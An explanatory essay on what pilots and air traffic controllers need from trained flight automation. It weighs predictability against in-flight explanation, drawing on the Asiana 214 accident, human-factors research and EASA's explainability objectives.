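# Predictability or explanation: what pilots and controllers need from learned flight automation

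## What learned flight automation is, and what its operators need to know

Flight automation is software that flies an aircraft, advises the people who fly it, or helps to keep aircraft apart. For most of its history, engineers have written this software rule by rule. In *learned flight automation*, they instead fit the software's behaviour to data from recorded flights, labelled images or long simulator runs. Its *operators* are the pilots, remote pilots and air traffic controllers who use or supervise it while it works. They often have only seconds to decide whether to let it carry on. Some people argue that operators need behaviour they can anticipate in that time, while others argue that they need to know the software's reasons. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from the older, hand-written kind of automation.

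### How a conventional autopilot works

An airliner's automation controls speed and height mainly through the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down, and the engines, which supply thrust. Either can control speed. In a climb, the autothrottle (which moves the thrust levers) can set a fixed high thrust while the autopilot holds the airspeed by raising or lowering the nose. On an approach to land, the autopilot follows the descent path and the autothrottle controls the speed. Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.2* (2000) tabulates how these roles change with the task.

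Each such arrangement is a *mode*, meaning a named, discrete state in which the automation follows one known rule. Pilots select most modes with buttons, and the automation enters others on its own. The flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of the main flight display, shows the names of the active modes. James Albright's case study, which reprints long passages of an official accident report, gives definitions for the Boeing 777's autothrottle modes. In SPD, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers to hold a target airspeed. In THR, it sets the thrust that a climb or descent requires. In HOLD, it cuts power to the motors that drive the levers and leaves the levers where they are.

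A pilot who knows the rules of an autoflight system can in principle work out what it is doing from a few abbreviations on the annunciator, but there are a great many rules. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward noted in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* that the logic diagrams for an autoflight system typically run to dozens of pages, and that the full detail is probably too complex even for the engineers who created it. Pilots get by with simplified versions. Several of the Boeing 757 and 767 pilots who answered the survey also wrote in the margin that they did not always consult the annunciator, though they knew they should.

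### What training changes

A trained network does the same job without needing named states. It computes *u* = *f*(*x*; *w*), where *x* is a list of numbers from the sensors, such as airspeed, altitude, pitch angle and distance from the intended path; *w* is the set of weights; and *u* is the output, such as an elevator deflection and a thrust setting, or a recommended heading. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. Training searches for weights that make the outputs match recorded examples or score well in simulation.

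Engineers choose the inputs, the training procedure and the measure of success, but they never write a line of code telling the aircraft to level off at the selected altitude. If it levels off, that is because weights with that effect scored well in training, and no single weight has a name that an annunciator could display. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that engineers can trace an output of ordinary software through its documented logic, but need additional tools to find out why a trained model reached a conclusion.

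A designer can partly make up for the lack of named modes in learned automation by placing a trained component inside a conventional system with separate modes, such as one for the climb and another for the approach. Pilots then have names for some of what the automation is doing, but there is still no written rule for how it behaves within each mode.

Training is attractive because it can broaden the range of situations that flight automation handles. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems at Stanford University, observed in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes and aviation is starting to embrace it* (2026) that existing cockpit automation works within a narrowly defined scope, whereas designers intend the newer systems to cope with a wider range of unexpected situations. Operators also have the least experience with these situations.

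### Three roles, and what is in use in late 2026

Operators' needs depend partly on what the software does. When it flies the aircraft, its outputs move the controls directly, and the pilot's task is to notice trouble and take over. When it advises the pilot, nothing happens until a person acts, and bad advice does no harm if the pilot recognises it. When it separates traffic, it proposes, or could in principle issue, the turns and level changes that keep aircraft a required distance apart. The operator is then a controller watching many aircraft at once, and the pilots who receive the instructions never see the software.

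Trained software is not flying airliners. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that AI already supports many commercial operations but has yet to move into safety-critical roles, where certification requires developers to connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements. The systems closest to the controls are still being tested. The label "AI" does not reliably show which parts of these systems engineers trained.

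Merlin Pilot, from the Boston company Merlin Labs, is the clearest example in the flying role. A CNN reporter rode in a Cessna Caravan, a small single-engined aircraft, while the system flew it from take-off to touchdown. A natural language processing model listened to a mock controller and answered by radio in a synthetic voice. When the test pilot said "Authorize", the aircraft turned. The company says it has completed hundreds of test flights and is working towards certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It also has a US Air Force contract, worth more than $100 million, to eventually bring the technology to C-130 transports. The language model is a learned component, but CNN did not report whether the part that moves the controls is trained, hand-written or a mixture, which a pilot supervising it would want to know.

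In *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, Siff (2026) counted more than a dozen companies working on AI products for cockpits. One advisory product, Daedalean's PilotEye, uses vision to detect hazards and help pilots avoid collisions. It is the most likely of these systems to be learned at its core, because picking out aircraft in camera images is a standard use of trained networks. Another advisory product, FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty during a decision. According to AVweb, it was one of ten finalists in a competition run by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which has yet to respond to public comments on its first proposed AI rules. Kairós says that crews will be able to trace the system's reasoning, but this doesn't show whether engineers trained it, since EASA's definition of AI now includes both symbolic systems, which work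 by explicit logic, and reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error.

Most learned tools have yet to reach US control rooms. The FAA plans to use AI in air traffic control by 2028, according to the summary printed with Siff's article. Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, described an advisory role for AI when he told CNN that controllers would go on controlling the airspace and that AI would make their jobs easier.

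### Wiener's three questions

Concern about what operators understand is much older than these products. In 1979, prompted by two congressional reports, NASA's Ames Research Center began to study whether automated cockpits had safety problems that nobody had looked for. It gave the project to Renwick Curry and to Earl Wiener, a professor at the University of Miami (Wiener, Chute and Moses, 1999, *Transition to Glass*). A decade later, *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reported on a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors.

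Human-factors researchers still use three questions about automation associated with Wiener's work: "What is it doing?", "Why is it doing that?" and "What will it do next?" Woods and Sarter (1998) extended the list in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* with remarks from their own studies, including "How did I get into this mode?"

The first question is about the present, and a display can answer it. *Transparency* means displaying, during operation, what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. A transparent display can therefore show the future as well as the present. For example, an arc on an airliner's map marks where the aircraft will reach its selected altitude.

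*Predictability* is the degree to which a trained operator can say in advance what the automation will do in a given situation. For example, an autopilot is predictable in one respect if a pilot descending towards a selected 5,000 feet can say that it will ease out of the descent just above that height and then hold it. The pilot bases this forecast on a *mental model*, which is what he or she believes about how the automation works. A pilot might believe, for instance, that an autothrottle always protects the airspeed once it is on. Mental models can be wrong, and a pilot can make forecasts just as readily from a wrong one.

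The question "Why is it doing that?" calls for an explanation. In hand-written automation, the rule is the explanation, if someone can find it. A trained network has no written rule to point to, so developers often use a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of why a model gave an output, produced afterward by a separate method. For example, a trained camera system might warn the pilot of traffic ahead, and a second program might then highlight the part of the image that most affected the warning.

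The questions overlap. A reason can lead to a forecast: a pilot who learns that the aircraft is turning to avoid a storm can guess that it will turn back afterwards. A good forecast can also make the reason unnecessary, because people seldom ask why something happened when they expected it. Both camps want operators to know what comes next, but they disagree about whether a person under time pressure predicts this better from familiarity with the system or from knowing its reasons.

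Woods and Sarter found that the potential for "automation surprises" is greatest when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, users have gaps in their mental models of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. They observed that crews generally discover their misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement rather than from the displays, and by then there may be little time to recover.

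### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 operating as Asiana Airlines flight 214 from Seoul struck the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The plane had a conventional, mode-based autothrottle. Roger Cox, the operational factors investigator on the case for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), wrote in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the automation "worked exactly as designed".

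The weather was clear. The radio beam that gives vertical guidance to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent visually, and five nautical miles out they were about 400 feet too high. The pilot flying was an experienced captain still training on the 777. He had already set 3,000 feet in the altitude window, the height to climb to if they abandoned the landing. The official report, the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), and the passages that Albright reprints give the sequence that followed:

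1. Wanting to descend faster, the pilot selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the selected altitude lay above it. The autothrottle switched from SPD to THR, and the thrust levers began to advance for a climb.
2. About three seconds later he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle. By design, overriding the levers in this situation puts the autothrottle into HOLD. The word appeared on the annunciator with a green box around it for ten seconds. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.
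3. HOLD lasts until one of five things happens. One of them is that the autopilot and both flight directors, which draw steering guidance on the two pilots' displays, are all off together. The crew switched off one flight director and left the other on. Had both been off at once, the autothrottle would have returned to SPD and held the approach speed of 137 knots.

The thrust levers stayed at idle for a minute and ten seconds. At 500 feet the aircraft was flying at exactly 137 knots, and it kept slowing to 103. According to Cox, 28 seconds passed between the speed falling below 137 knots and anyone adding thrust.

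The pilot flying was wrong about what the autothrottle would do next. He told investigators that it would always maintain the selected speed while it was on, and would resume doing so once he let go of the levers. He also relied on a feature that engages the autothrottle when speed falls too low, but that feature does not work in HOLD. The NTSB called this a "faulty mental model". Investigators also asked four of the airline's 777 instructors which mode would follow if a pilot pulled the levers back under those conditions. Two said HOLD, one said SPD, and one did not know. *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, reports similarly uneven knowledge among 202 airline pilots, with the share of complete and correct answers ranging from 19% to 86% depending on the scenario.

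The crew could not answer "what is it doing?" either, although one word displayed in front of them gave the answer. The question "why?" came last, when the pilot monitoring saw 120 knots at about 200 feet and thought the autothrottle might not be working. Impact was then some 18 seconds away, and the investigators' tests indicated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the ground if it had begun to climb 11 seconds before impact. That left about seven seconds to receive an explanation, understand it and act on it, though the crew did not need one to push the levers forward, which was the remedy.

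An explanation could have done more good when the levers first advanced, with more than 80 seconds remaining. Bramble, an NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said the pilot had apparently forgotten that he had selected 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier. A short message that the aircraft was climbing to 3,000 feet would have reminded him. But he would not have learned from it that pulling the levers back would end automatic speed control, which was what he most needed to know.

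The accident also shows that predictability differs from *determinism*, the property that identical inputs and internal state always give identical outputs. The 777's logic was deterministic in this respect, because the same override in the same state would produce HOLD every time. Yet half the instructors could not say that it would. Predictability depends on what operators have learned as well as on how the machine behaves.

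A single crash is limited evidence. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists the crew's mismanaged descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and late decision to go around among the probable causes, with fatigue as a contributing factor. The crew had an airspeed indicator in plain view throughout. But the Board also cited the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, and their inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. It proposed simpler design and better training. Both remedies assume that somebody can state the rule the pilots missed, but nobody has written out the rules that a learned control system follows.

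## The case for behaviour that operators can anticipate

People who put predictability first argue mainly from time. Their argument has four steps:

1. In the situations that matter most, the operator must act within seconds.
2. Reading a reason, and judging whether it is a good one, uses up some of those seconds.
3. A reason for what the automation has just done does not tell the operator what it will do next.
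4. The operator therefore has to rely on expectations learned beforehand.

Support for these steps comes from research on cockpit automation, human teamwork and robots, and most of it predates learned flight automation.

### How little time there is

The seven seconds left to the Asiana crew are one example, and the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) describes another in *The "Problem" of Automation*. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power from its outer right engine. The autopilot kept the nose from swinging to the right until it could compensate no further. By then the crew had no time to work out the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

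However, time was short only at the end. The engine had lost power gradually, and information would have helped the crew throughout that period. So the first premise holds for the last part of an emergency, but often not before then. It doesn't hold for a tool that proposes a change of route half an hour ahead.

The second premise is a matter of adding up. An explanation can help in an emergency only if

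*t*(notice) + *t*(read) + *t*(judge) + *t*(act) ≤ *T*,

where *T* is the time left before recovery becomes impossible. An operator who already knows what the automation will do can skip the reading and most of the judging. Designers can shorten the reading by shortening the text, but they have less control over the judging. If a display reads "avoiding traffic ahead", the pilot still has to look for the traffic.

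In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA counts an explanation as relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether the decision was appropriate. A pilot who reads an explanation but has no time to assess it gains little from it. EASA recognises that a detailed explanation takes up attention, while a terse one may leave the user without enough understanding.

### EASA's exception for time-critical situations

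EASA generally favours explanations, and the same concept paper sets objectives for *operational explainability*, which means giving end users understandable information on how a system reached its result. But in its guidance on timing, EASA accepts that in a time-critical situation the user will have "no need or benefit" from a real-time explanation.

This concession is narrower than it sounds. EASA gives it as one of four examples of explanations that could come after the automation has acted, and sets no time limit in seconds for it. Two pages earlier, EASA advises that users in more time-critical situations will need concise explanations, which suggests that they still need some explanation. The two passages are consistent if "time-critical" is a matter of degree, so that designers shorten the explanation when there is less time and postpone it when there is no time to use it, though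 EASA does not say this explicitly. EASA also describes the whole document as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance.

EASA's recommendations for the period before the automation acts are even closer to the predictability view. It observes that operators who learn in training how a system works can later explain its behaviour for themselves, and calls this "latent explainability". It also recommends that the system inform the crew before any action that affects the conduct of the flight. If a system can lower the undercarriage, for example, it should alert the crew first, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft performs. Advance notice also avoids startling them. EASA files both recommendations under explainability, but a defender of predictability would also ask for both.

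The philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) reached a similar position through a different argument in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*. He opposed a general principle that AI must be explicable, arguing that the need for an explanation depends on the particular decision and the harm it could do, and that a blanket rule would deprive society of the benefits of AI in many low-risk uses. Similarly, under EASA's first objective for operational explainability, applicants are expected to establish the need for an explanation separately for each output.

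Robbins's more radical "catch" is that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations should count in the decision. If people know that, he argued, they could write ordinary automation that applies those considerations, and would not need a trained system.

Neither argument transfers easily to flying. Many flight decisions can do great harm, so Robbins's own test would often require an explanation. The catch also assumes too much about the person receiving the explanation. A pilot can recognise that "turning left for smoother air" is a bad reason when there is a mountain on the left, without being able to list every consideration that should govern a turn.

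### What a reason leaves out

The third premise depends on what kind of reason the operator gets. One common kind of post-hoc explanation estimates how strongly each of a network's inputs affected its output, *u* = *f*(*x*), at the current input, *x*₀. In effect it describes the approximation

Δ*u* ≈ ∇*f*(*x*₀) · Δ*x*,

which gives the change in output for small changes of input near *x*₀. Suppose a collision-avoidance network advises a climb, and the explanation is that the other aircraft's closing speed mattered most. The pilot now knows something about that moment, but cannot work out from it what the network will advise if the other aircraft also starts to climb. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers about 0.7 nautical miles in ten seconds, and by then the inputs may be far from *x*₀.

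Unlike a ranking of influences, a statement of the automation's goal also lets operators predict where a manoeuvre will end, as "climbing to 3,000 feet" would have done for the Asiana pilot. EASA lists the underlying goal first among the things an explanation might contain. The third premise therefore holds for explanations that rank influences but is mostly false for those that state goals.

Defenders of predictability can accept this without giving up much, because their own literature already includes a requirement to show operators the automation's goals. The fifth challenge in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) is to make automated agents' targets, intentions, changes and upcoming actions obvious to the people who supervise them, so that the agents' actions are "sufficiently predictable".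 The remaining dispute is whether operators also need to know what caused a decision.

### Anticipation as a condition of working together

Klein and colleagues began by studying *joint activity* among people, in which several parties coordinate what they do. They gave it four requirements. The parties must agree, often tacitly, to work together; be able to predict one another; be able to direct one another; and maintain *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions they share. Prediction matters because each party can plan around the others only if it can accurately forecast what they will do.

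People acquire this ability slowly. According to Klein and colleagues, members of skilled teams become predictable to each other through shared knowledge and habits of coordination developed over long experience together. Organisations with high staff turnover make up for the missing experience with explicit procedures. In both cases, the preparation happens before it is needed, as the fourth premise requires.

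People often predict a colleague's actions by asking what they would do themselves, but Klein and colleagues warned that this usually fails with automated agents. They also noted that a more adaptable agent may be less predictable. If the automation keeps adjusting to its operator's working style, the operator has less reason to learn how it behaves, because that behaviour may change.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned these ideas into a method for designing robots that work with people. They reduced the requirements on the interface to three:

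- *Observability*: each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of its knowledge of the task and surroundings, visible to the others.
- *Predictability*: each party's actions are predictable enough for others to rely on when they plan their own.
- *Directability*: each party can influence what the others do, and they can influence it in return.

This list does not treat giving reasons as a separate requirement. Johnson and colleagues discussed a field study in which scientists worked with a remote robot in a desert, and problems arose over "why the robot made certain decisions". They classed this as a difficulty in predicting the robot. That may be right, but it assumes the answer to the question that divides the two camps, since the scientists might have wanted the robot's reasons to judge whether its decisions were correct.

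Johnson and colleagues wanted enough predictability, and enough of the other two properties, to support the work, rather than as much as possible. They noted that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Both they and Klein and colleagues offered design principles drawn from experience and earlier research, but neither group tested whether operators do better with predictable automation than with explained automation.

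### Feedback without a diagnosis

Norman's position is often close to this one, but his main concern was feedback. He argued that accidents blamed on too much automation come from automation that works silently. He imagined a captain who hands control to an autopilot on one flight and to the first officer on another. As an engine loses power, the autopilot compensates without any signal to the captain, while the first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more and wonder aloud what was happening.

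In that remark, the first officer only reports a trend that doesn't match expectations, without knowing its cause. Norman found the same thing in a real incident that a captain reported to NASA in 1987. The second officer was feeding all three engines from the number 2 fuel tank and noticed that the level in tank 3 was falling. He couldn't explain it, but he mentioned it. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin, and meanwhile noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. Fuel was pouring from the wing, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been quietly holding it level.

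The turned wheel had been in view all along. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, and the second officer missed the wheel too, even though he had read the incident report. So it isn't enough for information to be present in the cockpit, because crews can miss it, as the Asiana crew did when they didn't read the annunciator.

Norman's cases support part of the predictability argument. Operators can act well when told what is happening but not why, if they have an expectation to compare it with. He also held that people build their mental models from what a system shows them, so feedback on ordinary flights teaches the expectations they need on bad ones. But he wanted operators to have information during the flight as well as training before it, and step four leaves out the in-flight information. A defender of the argument can easily add it. A learned controller's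 corrections are as measurable as a conventional autopilot's, and a separate monitor could report that they are growing. Norman thought such a monitor was easy to write for any one known problem, but in 1989 nobody knew how to build one that would notice anomalies in general and report them without becoming a nuisance.

### Predictable and understandable are different properties

Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examined the same two ideas for military AI in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020). He summarises the common view as being that AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons.

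A system can be predictable without being explainable, or the reverse. A pilot who has watched a trained system make a hundred landings might accurately predict when it will raise the nose before touchdown, yet have no idea how the network decides. A pilot can also understand the rule "turn away from the nearest storm cell" but be unable to predict the next turn without seeing the radar picture.

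Those who favour predictability need this distinction, because otherwise they could not ask for one property without the other. Holland Michel treats both as widely valued and asks what level of each is appropriate in a given use, but does not rank them, so the case for ranking predictability first has to come from the argument about time.

### A system can be predictably wrong

Automation may do the wrong thing even when the operator knows exactly what it will do. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot can behave predictably and still make harmful contact, so they treat safety as a separate requirement.

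Engineers and regulators must first establish that the automation usually does the right thing, because predictability is not a substitute for safety. Predictability then helps operators handle the errors that remain. For example, an operator who knows that the system levels off late in a strong updraught can take over in advance. The operator must also be able to intervene, a property called directability.

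The reply works for errors that operators have already met or heard about, but it works less well for a system that has been right for the wrong reason. A camera-based landing system might learn to locate the runway partly from a row of hangars beside it. At its home airport it would land correctly every day, as the pilots expect, so nothing would prompt them to check it. An explanation that highlighted the hangars would expose the fault at once.

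Defenders of predictability can agree, but say that engineers should examine that explanation before the system enters service, because a pilot at 200 feet is badly placed to discover that a network has been relying on hangars. EASA allows for this division of labour by treating explainability for developers and for post-operations analysis separately from the explanations given to end users.

### Familiarity may fail in new situations

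The more serious objection concerns situations that no operator has seen, which designers hope learned automation will handle. UNIDIR (2021), summarising a report on the data problems of military autonomous systems, warned that such systems will fail in ways that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". They may not perform as well in real use as in testing.

Measures of predictability can hide the problem. Pagliarani and colleagues score a robot's motion by

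*M* = (1/*N*) log *p*(*ξ* | *g*, *s*),

where *ξ* is the path the robot took in *N* steps, *g* is its goal, *s* is the context, and *p* is the probability that a model of human expectations assigns to that path. A score nearer zero means a better match. Suppose people gave each of 1,000 steps a probability of 0.9, given the steps before it. The score is −0.105. If a single step was instead a sudden lunge to which they gave one chance in a thousand, the score falls only to −0.112. Pagliarani and colleagues accordingly want evaluators to report rare and extreme behaviour as well, since one unexplained lunge may outweigh many ordinary trials.

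Defenders of predictability have two replies. The first is that explanations are also weakest in unfamiliar situations, because the operator would have to absorb an unfamiliar reason within the same few seconds. This is a fair point about emergencies, but it doesn't apply when the situation is new and there are minutes to spare.

The other reply is to make the system respond to novel situations in a familiar way. Engineers declare an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and monitors check whether the aircraft is still inside it. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that a robot's fallback behaviour outside validated conditions be simple and recognisable. Operators then need to learn one response instead of many unfamiliar ones. EASA wants operators' training to include procedures for the monitors' warnings, and wants the system to report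 unsafe operating conditions early enough for operators to act.

This is the best answer available to those who favour predictability, but it works only if the monitor detects the new situation, even when the sensor readings are ordinary, and if there is a simple behaviour that is also safe. Both are hard to guarantee. A kitchen robot can often stop and wait for instructions, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback may be to hold height and heading and return control to the pilot. A well-trained pilot will anticipate the handover but will still have to decide where to fly.

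## The case for explaining decisions to operators during flight

People who want automation to give its reasons base their argument on decisions that leave minutes to think, such as a change of route, an early descent or the choice of a diversion airport. They can accept that no pilot will read an explanation in the last seven seconds before impact, but they hold that an operator who gets no reasons during the rest of the flight gradually loses the ability to supervise.

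EASA expects that as designers give learned systems more authority, users will become less aware of the logic behind the systems' automatic decisions. Users may then work less well with the systems and trust them less, so EASA concludes that the systems will need to explain what they do. This is an expectation, not an experimental finding, but the mechanism is easy to see. A pilot learns the weather, fuel state and runway lengths when planning a diversion by hand, but can accept a ready-made plan without learning any of them.

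### Sound surprises and errors

Suppose a trained adviser recommends the farther of two airports when the pilot expected the nearer. It may have taken account of a change in the wind that the pilot missed, or it may have misread the data. The recommendation looks the same in both cases. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a surprising recommendation is wrong:

*P*(wrong | surprise) = *eq* / (*eq* + (1 − *e*)*s*),

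where *e* is the share of all recommendations that are wrong, *q* is the share of wrong ones that surprise the pilot, and *s* is the share of right ones that do. Take *e* = 1%, *q* = 90% and *s* = 5% as an illustration. A surprising recommendation is then wrong about 15% of the time. A pilot who rejects every surprise throws away more than five good recommendations for each bad one, and a pilot who accepts every surprise catches no errors at all.

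Pilots can check the reason for a recommendation. If the reason is a crosswind above the aircraft's limit at the nearer airport, the pilot can look at the latest weather report. Suppose that 15% of recommendations are wrong, and that the reason fails such a check for half of the wrong recommendations but only 5% of the right ones. A failed check then raises the chance of error from 15% to about 65%, and a passed check lowers it to about 9%. But if the reasons sound equally convincing whether the recommendation is right or wrong, the chance stays at 15% and the pilot has wasted time.

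Defenders of predictability can reply that designers should reduce *s* instead. If only one right recommendation in a thousand surprised the pilot, a surprising one would be wrong 90% of the time, and the pilot could treat surprise as a warning. This is a good answer for an autopilot holding altitude but a poor one for a diversion adviser, because an adviser whose right recommendations almost never surprise the pilot seldom tells the pilot anything new.

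### Lessons that carry over

Reasons may also help operators predict what the automation will do. A pilot who has seen the adviser choose the farther airport six times might conclude that it tends to choose large airports. If the pilot had learned that the crosswind at the nearer airport was over the limit each time, they would expect the adviser to choose the nearer one once the wind drops. Both beliefs fit the first six decisions, so a pilot who wasn't given the reason would have to see a decision made in lighter wind to tell which was right.

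An explanation such as "crosswind over the limit" works because it states a condition that the pilot can look for again, which a ranking of influences does not. The explanation must also be true, because a pilot who learns a plausible but false reason will apply it to later cases with more confidence than one who was only guessing.

### Endsley's distinction and Chen's three levels

In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, distinguished transparency from explainability, which people often confuse. Transparency supports *situation awareness* in real time by helping a person grasp what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Explainability is mostly retrospective. It covers the logic or factors behind an output, and mainly helps by improving a person's mental model.

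On this account, an explanation that arrives too late for one decision can still help with the next. This somewhat weakens both the objection that operators have too little time for explanations during flight and the case for giving them then, since an instructor could go through the same decision with the crew afterwards. Explanation during flight has a clear advantage over a debriefing only while the operator can still accept, reject or change the decision.

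Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory built a design scheme on Endsley's account of situation awareness. Their *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014) was about intelligent agents in general, not learned flight automation in particular. It sorts the information that a display can give into three levels, shown here with invented messages from a diversion system:

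- Level 1 covers the agent's goal, status and current actions: "Diverting to Lyon, turning left."
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it is working under: "Thunderstorm over Geneva, fuel for 50 minutes."
- Level 3 covers its predictions and their uncertainty: "Landing in 31 minutes, with fuel for a further 19, give or take 4."

So this model of transparency contains both a reason and a forecast, and a designer can supply the forecast without the reason. For a network that flies the aircraft, software can compute a predicted path by repeating

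*x*ₖ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ₖ, *f*(*x*ₖ; *w*)),

where *f* is the trained controller, *x*ₖ is the state of the aircraft and its surroundings at step *k*, and *F* is a model of how that state changes in one step. Nobody has to understand the network to do this. The forecast is only as good as *F*, which has to include the wind and any other traffic, and its errors accumulate with each step.

Level 2 is harder to fill for a learned system because there is no written rule to display, but a forecast cannot replace it entirely. If the network has misidentified a taxiway as the runway, a Level 3 display may accurately show the aircraft landing on the taxiway. The pilot can intervene after noticing where the projected path ends, but a message showing which markings the system identified as the runway might alert a pilot who misses this.

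### How much explanation EASA expects

EASA says that end users need explanations to help them trust a system, anticipate its behaviour and understand its decisions. How much explanation they need depends on how authority is split between the person and the machine. In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA divides AI into three levels, each with two parts. These levels measure authority, so they are unrelated to Chen's levels.

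| Level | Who decides and acts | EASA's example | Explanation expected in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The user, with better information | Enhanced detection of nearby traffic | No more than for existing systems |
| 1B | The user, with help in choosing | Adviser proposing the best diversion | Enough to support the user's decision |
| 2A | The system does tasks allotted in advance, under the user's oversight | Automatic configuration for an approach | Enough for the two to cooperate |
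| 2B | User and system share a goal and can reallocate tasks as they go | Virtual co-pilot for single-pilot flights | Enough to collaborate, negotiate and argue |
| 3A | The system, with a user who can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Whatever the user needs in order to override |
| 3B | The system alone | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

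For Level 3A, EASA says little more than that the explanation should be "appropriate". Yet the argument that operators need explanations because they lose awareness is strongest at this level, since the user no longer watches any one aircraft continuously. A drone manager deciding whether to override one of eight aircraft may need an explanation more than a co-pilot does, but has less time to read it.

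### The ten objectives

EASA turns these expectations into ten objectives, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-19, for the *applicant*, the company seeking approval. EXP-10 asks the applicant to establish which outputs need an explanation. The next seven cover five attributes that EASA proposes so that people can assess explanations in practice:

- *Understandability* (EXP-11). The explanation must be clear and unambiguous, and the user must be able to make sense of it in the context of the task.
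- *Relevance* (EXP-12). The user must be able to judge from it whether the decision was appropriate. Besides the goal, EASA suggests including the assumptions behind the system's training, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-off between safety and cost, and the sources of its data.
- *Level of abstraction* (EXP-13 and EXP-14). The amount of detail should suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system. Where the system allows customisation, users should be able to adjust the detail.
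- *Timeliness* (EXP-15 and EXP-16). The applicant must decide when explanations appear, and users must be able to ask for one, or for more detail.
- *Validity* (EXP-17). The applicant must ensure that the explanation is valid.

Of the last two objectives, EXP-18 requires training on warnings from the monitors, which track the system's confidence in its output and its operational design domain. EXP-19 requires timely reports of unsafe conditions.

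A confidence estimate is a useful part of an explanation. EASA wants learned systems to estimate the certainty of each output and to include the estimate in explanations where needed. In the diversion example, a low confidence figure could prompt the pilot to check a recommendation they would otherwise have accepted as routine. This helps only if the figure is usually low when the system is wrong.

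Some of the guidance has conflicting effects. EASA observes that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who do not may ask for more. If designers follow this pattern, the users least inclined to check the system will have the least information for checking it. EASA also allows the level of detail to change automatically with the context, within limits set at the design stage. This could reduce how much a busy pilot has to read, but it also gives the pilot another automated function to anticipate. A missing line on the display could mean either that there is no explanation to report or that the software has hidden it.

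EASA suggests ways of meeting EXP-11 to EXP-16, but for EXP-17, which covers the validity of explanations, it gives only a one-sentence objective. The other objectives depend on this one. An applicant could produce clear, brief and prompt explanations and still have no agreed way to show that they reflect what the network computed.

### Before, during and after an action

EASA's advice on timing depends on how soon a decision will affect the flight. The more an explanation concerns short-term tactics, the more EASA wants it before the action. Strategic information, such as the purpose of a new route, can come while the system is carrying out the decision. Explanations after the action can answer a user's request or update the user's picture of the situation. EASA also makes an exception for time-critical situations, where the explanation can come after the action.

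In its landing-gear example, EASA wants the system to tell the crew before it acts, but leaves open whether they should have to acknowledge the message. Requiring acknowledgement gives the crew a veto but may delay an urgent action. Without that requirement, the crew must act quickly if they want to stop the system.

The message can be very short if the crew already know from training why the system lowers the gear, an example of what EASA calls *latent explainability*. Suppose instructors teach a crew that the system lowers the gear early when the aircraft is too high and too fast on an approach. When "Lowering gear" appears, the pilots can infer the reason. If they notice that they are high and fast before any message appears, they can also predict that the gear will come down.

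An instructor can explain the automation's decisions on the ground, where there is time to discuss them, so that pilots can predict its behavior in flight. Someone who puts predictability first could accept nearly all of this. The remaining disagreement is about situations that training did not cover, in which the crew must get an explanation from the system during flight or do without one.

Latent explainability is easier to provide for hand-written automation, because an instructor can look up its rules. For learned automation, someone must first run tests to find a pattern, such as "lowers the gear early when high and fast", and then find out how often it fails. The crew learns a summary of the automation's behaviour, which may leave out an exception they later meet. EASA does not say how accurate such a summary should be.

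### The legal position in late 2026

These objectives are not yet binding law. EASA can apply material from a concept paper to an individual certification project, but general requirements need rulemaking. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists three aims for the rulemaking task, RMT.0742: to make AI trustworthy in response to the EU's AI Act, to enable its use in the areas of aviation that the Act names, and to enable its use in other areas, such as aerodromes.

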